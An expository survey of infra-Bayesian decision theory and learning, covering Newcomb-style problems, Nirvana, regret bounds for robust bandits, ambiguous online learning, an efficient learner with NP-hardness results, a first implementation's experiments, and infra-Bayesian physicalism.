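An agent following updateless decision theory chooses the policy with the highest expected reward before it observes anything, and then sticks to that policy. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that an agent whose belief function represents a single policy-dependent environment chooses exactly the policies that are optimal under this theory. If the belief function represents a set of such environments, the agent chooses a policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. The theorem doesn't require pseudocausality, so it also covers the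 transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor.

Counterfactual mugging shows how the infra-Bayesian update handles environments that predict the agent. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But after the coin lands heads, paying looks like a pure loss. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the world, both recommend refusing.

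An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the tails branch after seeing heads, because the update moves that branch's expected reward into the constant. If the predictor expected payment, the constant is 5,000. Paying reduces the total by 50, to 4,950, and refusing leads to Nirvana. If the predictor expected refusal, the constant is 0. Refusing leaves the total at 0, and paying leads to Nirvana. The worst case is therefore 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

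The infra-Bayesian agent also departs from evidential decision theory in XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are termites or the agent will pay, but not both. Paying is therefore good evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But a policy of paying costs $990 a round on average and leaves the chance of termites at 1 percent. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that the infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay.

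In these examples, an ordinary Bayesian prior combined with updateless decision theory would give the same choices, and a reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked why one shouldn't use that instead. The reply was that the main advantage of infra-Bayesianism is in dealing with unrealizable problems. Updateless decision theory picks a policy for a world the agent can already describe, and a Bayesian prior still needs a grain of truth.

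Choosing correctly in these examples is only part of what the agent needs. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls its analysis "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent starts with the right hypothesis. In repeated play, an agent with the Newcomb hypothesis in its class must learn to one-box to keep its regret on that hypothesis low, but a designer still has to include the hypothesis in the class.

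### Impossibility or patch

There is a good defence of Nirvana, the infinite reward for something that never happens, even though it looks like a trick to get the desired answer. Under maximin, giving an environment infinite value for a policy has the same effect as deleting that environment from the policy's set. An agent that assumed the best case would need an infinite penalty instead. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that one can add Nirvana to a pseudocausal belief function and remove it again without changing anything, so anyone who considers it an "ugly hack" can work with belief functions alone.

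The infinite reward still causes problems, because even a tiny chance of error can greatly change the agent's worst case. In the first transparent problem, suppose the predictor is wrong 1 percent of the time. If Murphy picks the false prediction that the agent always two-boxes, the box is full 1 percent of the time. An agent that one-boxes on a full box then contradicts the prediction and goes to Nirvana. A 1 percent chance of infinite reward is worth infinity, so Murphy avoids this environment, and the agent's worst case is about $990,000. The same argument works for an error rate of one in a trillion, but if the error rate is exactly zero, the worst case drops to $1,000.

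Appel and Kosoy fix this by giving some routes to Nirvana an infinitesimal probability, which is smaller than any positive real number but still enough to make Murphy avoid them. This gives the right answer for a perfect predictor, but the trick looks most ad hoc here, because the agent's choice depends on an event whose ordinary probability is zero. Updating also needs a special step. If a branch that the observation ruled out contained Nirvana, the constant would become infinite, so the update rule first discards any measure where this happens.

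They think it would be cleaner for Nirvana to give the highest ordinary reward in every later round. But the agent would then need a reasonable chance of exposing a false prediction before too long, or Murphy could still gain by using one.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a later version without infinite reward. When the agent contradicts a prediction, the branch ends and its probability is missing from the total. This missing probability represents the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a missing branch adds nothing to that loss. In the original Newcomb's problem, a false prediction would give the agent zero loss, so Murphy, who tries to maximize the loss, predicts correctly and the agent one-boxes.

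This version handles imperfect predictors more gradually. Suppose the predictor in the first transparent problem always fills the box for an agent that would one-box on seeing it full, and fills it by mistake 1 percent of the time for an agent that wouldn't. In a single round, Murphy loses only 1 percent of the probability by making a false prediction, so the agent is indifferent between always two-boxing and two-boxing only when the box is empty. Over many rounds, the second policy becomes much better because false predictions are likely to be exposed. The chance that 100 false predictions all go unexposed is 37 percent, and for 1,000 it is less than 0.005 percent. If we convert losses back into dollars and count a missing branch as $1,001,000 a round, the second policy has a worst-case average of about $635,000 over 100 rounds and $997,000 over 10,000. The worst-case average for always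 two-boxing stays at $11,000. For any pseudocausal problem, the worst-case loss of the agent's best policy converges to the lowest loss achievable in the real problem as the number of rounds grows.

Missing probability represents impossibility more convincingly than infinite reward does. It also erases any losses the agent suffered earlier in the same branch, which would be strange for a reward but makes sense if the whole branch could never have happened. The remaining case is the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, where no number of rounds exposes a false prediction. Functional decision theory also gets this case right. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes infra-Bayesianism as an approximation to functional decision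 theory, with the advantage that it can be run as code in a learning agent.

An agent that learns from experience can avoid this failure. If it tried one-boxing when the box was full, it would earn a million, and a learner that compared whole policies by their results would notice. A perfect predictor is an extreme assumption, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the first implementation of infra-Bayesianism, defines Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is highly accurate but may be wrong. But very rare errors help only an agent with a very long future. If the predictor fills the box by mistake once in a million rounds, the agent typically has to wait hundreds of thousands of rounds before it can expose a false prediction.

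## Regret bounds, computing cost and a first implementation

How long an infra-Bayesian agent takes to learn depends on how fast its regret grows. Most known regret bounds are for robust bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among arms and each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set of outcomes. These bounds show that an agent can learn many classes of partial hypotheses from a reasonable amount of data. Learning them with a reasonable amount of computation is harder, and the one published implementation handles only very small problems.

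### The robust bandit game

In Kosoy and Pathak's version of the game, an adversary begins by picking the true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution.
4. The learner gets a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

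The adversary can use the whole history and needn't follow a fixed rule. The benchmark is again V, the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis.

Suppose each of two arms gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Under the true hypothesis, the probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. Arm 2 has the better worst case, so V is 0.4. If the actual probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, a learner that always picks arm 2 has no regret by this standard, but its regret against the best arm in hindsight averages 0.3 a round.

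With two arms, a learner can meet both standards. Peter Auer and colleagues devised Exp3, a weighting rule for learners that see only the chosen arm's reward. A learner using Exp3 does nearly as well as the best arm in hindsight. Arm 2 would have earned at least 0.4 a round whatever the adversary did, so the learner earns nearly 0.4 a round or more. Kosoy and Pathak note that this works for any finite number of arms.

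When a decision is a policy for an episode of many steps, regret against the best choice in hindsight can be forced to grow exponentially with the length of the episode. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems, found by Yi Tian and colleagues, where this happens. No such result holds for regret against V.

Because the guarantee holds for every true hypothesis in the class, the learner often has to earn more than 0.4 a round. In the example, if the class also contains "arm 1 pays at least 65 percent of the time" and this is true, the learner must earn nearly 0.65.

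### Linear hypotheses and their geometry

When there are too many arms to try, the learner needs hypotheses that connect them. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) proved a regret bound of order √T for a large class in which each hypothesis is a system of linear equations about the outcome.

For example, let an arm be a number x from −1 to 1, and let the outcome be a point (u, v) in a disc of radius 1. The reward is u + v. Under the true hypothesis, v is 0.6x on average and u is constrained only by the disc. For each arm, the possible average outcomes form a horizontal line across the disc at height 0.6x, and the worst one is at the left end. For x = 1, the worst outcome is (−0.8, 0.6), with a reward of −0.2. Every other arm has a lower worst-case reward, so V is −0.2. If the coefficient were −0.6 instead of 0.6, the best arm would be x = −1. The learner has to discover the coefficient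 while the adversary chooses u.

Up to constants and logarithms, Kosoy's bound is

Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(WT)

Z is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class and W is the number of dimensions of the equations. R acts as a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors. s is the sine of the angle at which the set of allowed distributions meets the boundary of the set of all distributions. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound.

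The disc shows why the angle matters. With a coefficient of 0.6, an error of 0.01 changes the worst-case reward of x = 1 by about 0.017. With a coefficient of 1, the line for x = 1 only touches the top of the disc, so the worst-case reward is 1. If the coefficient is 0.99 instead, the line cuts through the disc and reaches 0.14 to the left, so the worst-case reward falls by about 0.15 to 0.85, nearly nine times the change at 0.6.

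### Decisions with several steps

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any problem where an agent repeatedly makes a decision and sees an observation. The decision can be a policy for a whole episode, such as one game, and the observation can be everything that happens during the episode, so their algorithm covers a form of reinforcement learning.

The algorithm makes predictions with a market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits in the long run if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside the hypothesis's credal sets. The algorithm chooses predictions that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep profiting forever, so the predictions come to satisfy every true hypothesis, at least approximately.

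A prediction can satisfy a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose an arm always pays 0.8, the hypothesis is that it pays at least 0.7, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against this prediction, because 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, so the agent keeps overestimating its reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, a bettor who profits when the market overestimates the agent's reward.

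The market's error is the squared Hellinger distance from its prediction to the nearest distribution that the hypothesis allows. This is 0 if the prediction is inside the credal set, and never more than 1. For N hypotheses, one of them true, the expected errors add up to at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, the limit is about 14.5 however long the game lasts, much as the mixture bound limits a Bayesian learner's total loss.

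The agent then has to turn predictions into decisions. In one version of the calculation, it chooses the probability of each action so as to minimise the highest value, over all hypotheses, of

(reward the hypothesis guarantees) − (reward the market predicts) − γ · (distance from the prediction to the hypothesis)

where the last two terms are averages over the agent's choice of action, and γ sets the value of information. A hypothesis may guarantee much more than the market expects the agent to get. That is acceptable only if the agent's actions will test the hypothesis, because its predictions about them differ from the market's.

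The lowest value the agent can achieve is called the decision-estimation coefficient, after a similar quantity that Dylan Foster and colleagues defined for ordinary hypotheses. If a version of it shrinks at least as fast as some power of the market's error, and the market learns fast enough, regret is of order T^p for some p below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such regret. The bounds determine which classes can be learned with such regret, but not the best possible exponent. In one case the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is only of order √T.

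For linear robust bandits, the new method replaces the Z² in the earlier bound with Z, which is a hundredfold improvement when Z is 100. For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, each hypothesis gives a credal set of next states and rewards for every state, action and step. If the total reward in an episode is suitably limited to about 1, regret after T episodes is of order

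H · √(S³AT).

The earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, was of order H² · (SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). One of its two factors of H comes only from their bounding the reward differently. If we adjust for this and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million with ten states and four actions.

Appel and Kosoy don't have an efficient way to run their algorithm, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm achieves regret of order √T in their setting. An efficient algorithm with that regret exists for two-player games in which the agent sees its opponent's moves. But in their setting the "opponent" stands for everything the hypothesis doesn't specify, and an agent usually can't observe all of that.

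### Predicting what is possible

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, studies a simpler problem without probabilities. A hypothesis lists the labels that are possible in each situation. If the task is to learn Python's syntax, for example, the situation is the text so far and the label is the next character. A line that begins "2=" must continue with another "=". After "2==", the next character could be 3 or x but not #.

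The learner predicts a set of labels and then sees which label occurs. It can make two kinds of mistake:

- An overconfidence mistake, if the label that occurs isn't in its set.
- An underconfidence mistake, if its set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out.

If underconfidence mistakes didn't count, a learner could avoid all mistakes by listing every label. But the learner often can't detect an underconfidence mistake, because an impossible label looks the same as a possible one that hasn't occurred yet.

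Kosoy proves that, for any class with finitely many labels, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N (up to logarithmic factors), or grows in proportion to N. In classical online learning, where each situation has one correct label, only the first and last of these occur.

An example adapted from one of Kosoy's shows where √N comes from. There are infinitely many situations and two labels, 0 and 1. In one special situation only 1 is possible, and in all the others both labels are possible. The learner isn't told which situation is special. It can predict {0, 1} on the first √N visits to each situation, then predict {1} if only 1s have appeared there, and return to {0, 1} permanently if a 0 appears. Its underconfidence mistakes all happen in the special situation, so there are at most √N. Each overconfidence mistake requires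 more than √N visits to a different situation, so there are at most √N of those too. In 10,000 rounds, this learner makes at most 200 mistakes, and by Kosoy's result no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 99.

If there are 100 situations, the learner needn't make more than 99 mistakes, however long the game lasts. That is still many more than in classical online learning, where the halving argument limits a learner with 100 hypotheses to six mistakes. Mistakes grow in proportion to N if, for example, every situation has a single possible label and the labels of different situations are unrelated. The adversary can then show a new situation each time and make every prediction wrong.

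The same three growth rates occur in apple tasting, a problem where the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. Kosoy explains the match by translating any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same number of mistakes.

In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) ask less of the learner, which has to name only one of the correct labels. They also consider an agnostic version of their problem, whereas Kosoy's theorem requires the true hypothesis to be in the class and never to be wrong. One of her motivating examples is a messaging app that learns which emojis suit a conversation, but she acknowledges that real users sometimes pick one that makes no sense.

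### A learner that runs in polynomial time

The early bandit work did not consider how much computation its algorithms needed. *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a forum post about that work, says there was no efficient algorithm because nobody had got around to finding one. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published an efficient algorithm for a special case, along with proofs that several similar cases are intractable. In the special case, which includes the disc example, the arms fill one ball, the outcomes fill another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome.

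To count as efficient, a learner must run in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem, and its regret must be at most of order T^(1−α) for some fixed α above zero. If regret only had to grow more slowly than T, a learner could put off an exponentially long calculation until so many rounds had passed that the calculation's running time counted as polynomial in T.

Their first learner plays the same arm throughout each block of n rounds, so that random noise in the average outcome shrinks to about 1/√n. It then combines the arm and the average outcome into a single vector, which in the disc example is (1, x, u, v). Without noise, all these vectors would satisfy v = 0.6x and so lie in a flat subspace.

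The learner represents what it knows of this subspace by an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball around the origin. An average outcome is plausible for an arm if their joint vector lies inside the ellipsoid. Before each block, the learner chooses an arm as follows:

- If some arm has no plausible outcome, it plays that arm.
- Otherwise, it plays the arm whose worst plausible outcome gives the highest reward.

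If the average outcome of the block turns out to be implausible, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

This way of choosing is optimistic, because the learner largely ignores bad outcomes until it has seen something like them. Suppose that x = 1 at first gives an average outcome of (0.5, 0.6) and a reward of 1.1. The learner may keep playing this arm for as long as that lasts. If the adversary then switches to (−0.8, 0.6), the learner stretches the ellipsoid and reconsiders. This can't happen very often, because each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least √2, and the volume can't grow without limit. The learner doesn't need to know about any part of the subspace that the adversary never uses.

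The number of blocks with a stretch is of order log n, and each costs at most about n in regret. Every other block has an average reward of at least V minus about 1/√n, so it costs about √n, and there are at most T/n such blocks. The total regret is about

n · log n + T/√n.

Blocks of T^(2/3) rounds balance the two terms, so regret is of order T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. When T is a million, each block lasts 10,000 rounds.

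The second learner improves on this by ending a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough. Let p(x, y) measure how implausible outcome y is for arm x, with a value of 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid. The learner plays the arm with the highest value of

min [reward(x, y) + λ · p(x, y)]

where the minimum is over all outcomes y and λ is about √T. An implausible bad outcome still counts, but the penalty makes it less likely to be the minimum. After each round, the learner calculates p for the average outcome so far and ends the block once the number of rounds times p reaches 1. An average with p = 0.5 ends the block after two rounds, while one with p = 0.01 takes 100.

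About log T blocks suffice. Each adds regret of order √T, and the remaining error adds about 1/√T per round, or about √T over T rounds, so the total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on √T, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T was already known to be the limit.

Choosing the arm is the difficult calculation, because the learner has to maximise a quantity that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, so the learner only has to maximise once, over the arm and some extra variables. Problems of this type are often intractable, but this one has only six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension of the balls. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve such problems approximately in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed.

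Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then used their notes to improve the bound to √T. They also used AI models to draft the proofs in the appendix.

The constants in the bound are large. In the disc example, the theorem limits average regret to about 0.8 per round after ten trillion rounds, although the best and worst possible rewards differ by only 2.8. A better choice of λ would lower this limit to about 0.03. Bounds of this kind are often much higher than a learner's actual regret, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments that would show by how much.

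### Small changes that make the problem intractable

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Kosoy and Pathak prove that three variants of their bandit problem are NP-hard:

- The outcomes fill a simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron, instead of a ball.
- The arms fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a cube, instead of a ball.
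- Both sets are still balls, but the constraints are trilinear, which lets the coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm.

In all three, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Learning must therefore be hard too, because such an agent could use an efficient learner to find a good arm. It could run the learner against a simulated adversary that always chose the worst outcome, then pick at random one of the arms the learner had played, which would probably be close to the best.

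The proof for the cube uses max-cut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each coordinate of the arm stands for a point and is 1 or −1 depending on that point's group. Kosoy and Pathak choose a hypothesis under which the worst-case reward rises with the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all links. A link between the groups adds 4 to this sum and a link within a group adds nothing, so finding the best arm means finding the best split. In a network of three points all linked to each other, one best arm is (1, 1, −1), which cuts two of the three links. A cube in 100 dimensions has only 200 faces but 2^100 corners, and any corner could be the best arm.

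The simplex is the most serious of the three exceptions. When an outcome is one of finitely many symbols, the possible probability distributions over them form a simplex, so the efficient algorithm doesn't cover this very common case. The trilinear variant belongs to the class for which Kosoy had already proved a √T regret bound, so that class includes problems where a learner can have enough data but not enough computing power. But NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and a learner might still handle typical ones.

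Learning can be hard even if the best arm is easy to find once the true hypothesis is known. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each outcome is a network on n points, and each arm is a group of k of those points. The reward is the fraction of pairs in the group that are linked. Under each hypothesis, the members of one particular group are all linked to each other in every round, and the other links can be anything. An agent that knows the true hypothesis picks that group and gets a reward of 1.

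Suppose the adversary shows the same network in every round. After one round, the learner has all the information it will ever get, and with unlimited computing power it could earn 1 in every later round. But to do that, it must find k points in the network that all link to each other, which is NP-hard. With 100 points and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups to check.

### The first implementation

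*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a workshop paper from May 2026, describes a program that represents infradistributions directly and updates them with the infra-Bayesian rule. The program doesn't use any of the algorithms above. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state, so an action never changes the choices available later.

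An infradistribution contains infinitely many affine measures, but the program stores only the corners of the set, because these are enough to find the lowest value of any reward function. The update can't create new corners, so the list never grows. The developers build an agent's beliefs from three components:

- A single affine measure, for an environment the agent knows exactly.
- A weighted mixture, for ordinary uncertainty.
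- A union without weights, for Knightian uncertainty, where only the worst member counts.

For each arm of a bandit, the program records only the number of pulls and the number of rewards. In each round, it calculates the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a grid, including randomized ones, and samples an action from the policy with the highest value. When the developers gave it a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits, as the theory requires.

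They then tested it on the two arms described earlier, with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. They compared the infra-Bayesian agent, which always picks arm 2, with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of the extreme values. A Bayesian agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 always picks arm 1, and loses 0.5 a round compared with the better arm if the probabilities are really 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent never loses more than 0.3 a round.

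These are weak baselines. The developers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pick arm 2. They also note that their agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards, and they defend this as caution against an adversary that might be setting a trap. But Exp3 is safe against the same adversary. Its long-run average reward would be nearly 0.4 a round at worst, and nearly 0.7 if arm 1 kept averaging 0.7.

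The developers list linear regret as one limitation, meaning that the agent's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Whether regret is linear in this test depends on the benchmark. The agent can lose 0.3 a round forever compared with the better arm, but it never falls below V in expectation.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. For a predictor with accuracy a, always one-boxing earns 10a on average and always two-boxing earns 10(1 − a) + 1, so one-boxing is better when a is above 0.55. The agent made the right choice on both sides of this threshold. But the program already contained the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so the agent had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. Any agent that compared whole policies by expected reward would have made the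 same choices, so the test doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent can discover that something is predicting it.

### Caution in risky and safe worlds

The most informative experiment is a bandit with a possible trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents do assign one, which is either correct or badly wrong. Some are greedy, always picking the arm with the highest expected reward, and others use Thompson sampling.

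| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
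| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% risky | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with the wrong prior and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian.

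The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Under those settings, each pull of the trapped arm lowers expected reward by 9.6, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world lowers it by 0.4. A median regret of 39.6 in safe worlds therefore means the infra-Bayesian agent picked the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. It learned almost at once which arm gave more reward, then avoided that arm because it might be the trap. Its total reward in a typical run was about 30, when it could have been about 70.

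The same figures show how wrong a prior has to be before a Bayesian agent fails. If the agent assigns probability r to a risky world, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10r, and the other arm has 0.3. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is which therefore avoids the higher-reward arm, which may be a trap, whenever r is above 4 percent. One that started with even odds on the two kinds of world would be about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent and would lose about as much reward in safe worlds. The developers tested only priors of 1 and 99 percent.

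The experiment supports the narrower claim that a designer who can't estimate the risk can get cautious behaviour from the infra-Bayesian agent without choosing a number, whereas a Bayesian designer who chooses 1 percent when the truth is 99 percent gets a disaster. But the infra-Bayesian designer still has to decide to include the risky worlds in the set, and including them forfeits more than half the available reward if the world is safe.

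None of the tests involves planning over several steps, where it matters most that the agent keeps to its plan after an update. The developers say they have begun work on such problems. They haven't yet extended the program to continuous states, large hypothesis classes or learned approximations such as neural networks.

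## Attempts to join logical uncertainty with worst-case reasoning

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the environment unspecified, but the agent still has to work out what the rest of the hypothesis implies. The theory has no method for guessing the result of a calculation the agent hasn't finished. Logical induction does this with the market prices that Garrabrant and colleagues define, which serve as probabilities even for claims about the outputs of long-running programs and about the market's own probabilities. But those prices don't determine how to act, and the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about reward.

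The earlier work that combines markets with partial hypotheses doesn't join logical uncertainty with worst-case reasoning. Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* covers only prediction, and the bettors in Appel and Kosoy's 2025 algorithm bet on observations, not mathematics.

### Giving the agent a computer

Kosoy's approach to logical uncertainty, which she calls Turing reinforcement learning, gives an infra-Bayesian agent a computer and treats the computer as part of the environment, so that running a program is an experiment like any other.

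For example, suppose an agent can name the 87,653rd digit of π for a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or decline and get 0.3. Its hypothesis allows the digit to be anything, but requires the computer to print the correct one. Naming a particular digit has a worst case of 0, so without the computer the agent declines. If running the program reduces the reward by 0.05, the plan "run it and name whatever it prints" guarantees 0.95.

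This works when the agent has enough resources to do the computation. Otherwise, a logical inductor does better. If its prices for uncomputed digits stayed well above or below 0.1, a trader could profit by betting against them, so it would learn to assign each possible digit a probability of about 0.1, while this agent assigns them no definite probabilities. A designer could add the hypothesis that uncomputed digits behave like random ones, but a logical inductor would learn that pattern without being given it.

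### Which programs the universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removed the boundary between the agent and its environment. The agents described so far have hypotheses about their own observations. Physics is about particles and fields, so a hypothesis based on physics needs extra rules to translate these into observations, such as the pixels of the agent's camera. Kosoy and Appel think these bridge rules are probably longer than the laws of physics.

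Bridge rules also distort what the agent finds plausible. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis "ordinary physics until every pixel is black, then different physics" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics plus the bridge rules. If it takes ten extra bits, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis and keeps that ratio until the towel lands, because both make the same predictions until then. A physicist would give it far less weight, because a towel landing on one particular camera is very complicated to describe in terms of particles.

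A physicalist hypothesis avoids bridge rules by describing two things together. The first is a computational universe, which assigns an output to every program. Only one such assignment is mathematically correct, but the agent doesn't know which. Programs that never halt also get an output, which does no harm because the agent will never see evidence about it. The second is the state of the physical world, which each hypothesis may describe in its own terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. The hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs of the two. (Technically the set also includes measures that add up to less than 1, and the agent minimises its worst-case loss instead of maximising its worst-case reward.)

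The next step is to find out which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel say the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. They call the calculation that applies this test the bridge transform.

Suppose a hypothesis leaves a program's output completely open. If the output is 1, a certain lamp is on with probability 0.9, and if the output is 0, the lamp is on with probability 0.2. In any case where the universe doesn't run the program, changing the output must leave the lamp as it was. This limits the probability of such cases:

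- The lamp can be on without the program running with probability at most 0.2, because the hypothesis allows no more than that when the output is 0.
- The lamp can be off without the program running with probability at most 0.1, because the hypothesis allows no more than that when the output is 1.

The universe therefore runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp were always on for an output of 1 and always off for 0, the universe would certainly run it. If the lamp did not depend on the output, the hypothesis would give no reason to think the universe runs the program.

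When there are many programs, the bridge transform pairs each physical state with the set of computational universes that the state doesn't rule out. If a screen shows that a program's output is 1, the set contains only universes where that output is 1. The set can also represent partial facts, such as two programs having the same output.

A reader in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* asked whether ordinary probabilities would be enough. They wouldn't, because the bridge transform would then imply, more or less, that the universe runs every program. An agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't compare the world with one where the sum is 5. Knightian uncertainty about a program's output makes this comparison possible.

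### How the agent finds itself

The agent is also a program, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained how the agent can use this program to test whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent imagines that its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand, and then that it responds by raising the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs the agent's program on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

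For Kosoy, the number of copies of a program makes no difference: the universe either runs the program on a given history or doesn't. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms look like two copies, but she asks how to count one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires.

To compare policies, the agent keeps only the part of each hypothesis in which its program acts as the policy requires. Kosoy and Appel add an exception for false memories. If the agent had to take responsibility for what its program did when someone started it with an invented past, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. The policy therefore applies only to histories that the universe has run step by step from the beginning, with the agent's real actions in them, and only where the agent's computer has given correct answers.

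Kosoy told Filan that physicalism adds nothing to the treatment of logical uncertainty. The agent still learns about programs by running them, and physicalism puts that knowledge to use. She and Appel had not proved any regret bounds for physicalist agents, but she expected at least a simple one to hold: if an agent can give up almost nothing to run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Mathematics is a natural place to look for such experiments, since running a program is usually harmless while a physical experiment may be a trap.

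### Why more computation can never be worse

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. To want paperclips, the agent needs a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. It then wants the universe to run the computation of a world with many paperclips, so it values a simulated paperclip as much as a physical one. Kosoy accepts this, and finds it somewhat appealing that on such a view it doesn't matter whether we are living in a simulation.

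The monotonicity principle is harder to accept. It requires that, with the programs' outputs held fixed, the agent's loss never increases when the universe runs more programs. The principle follows from the bridge transform, which can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. A finer description of the world might always reveal more computations, perhaps in some structure below the level of quantum fields. An agent that assumes the worst will assume that any program it dislikes is running somewhere, so it has no reason to try to stop that program from running.

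Replying to a reader in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of its authors illustrates the principle with an agent that can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. Suppose a designer wants the agent to find the red room worse than not existing, and assigns the losses in the middle column. The agent acts on the highest loss among all cases that include at least the same experiences:

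| Experiences the universe runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent is now indifferent between the red room alone and neither room, and between the green room alone and both rooms, so it would give up nothing to prevent the red room.

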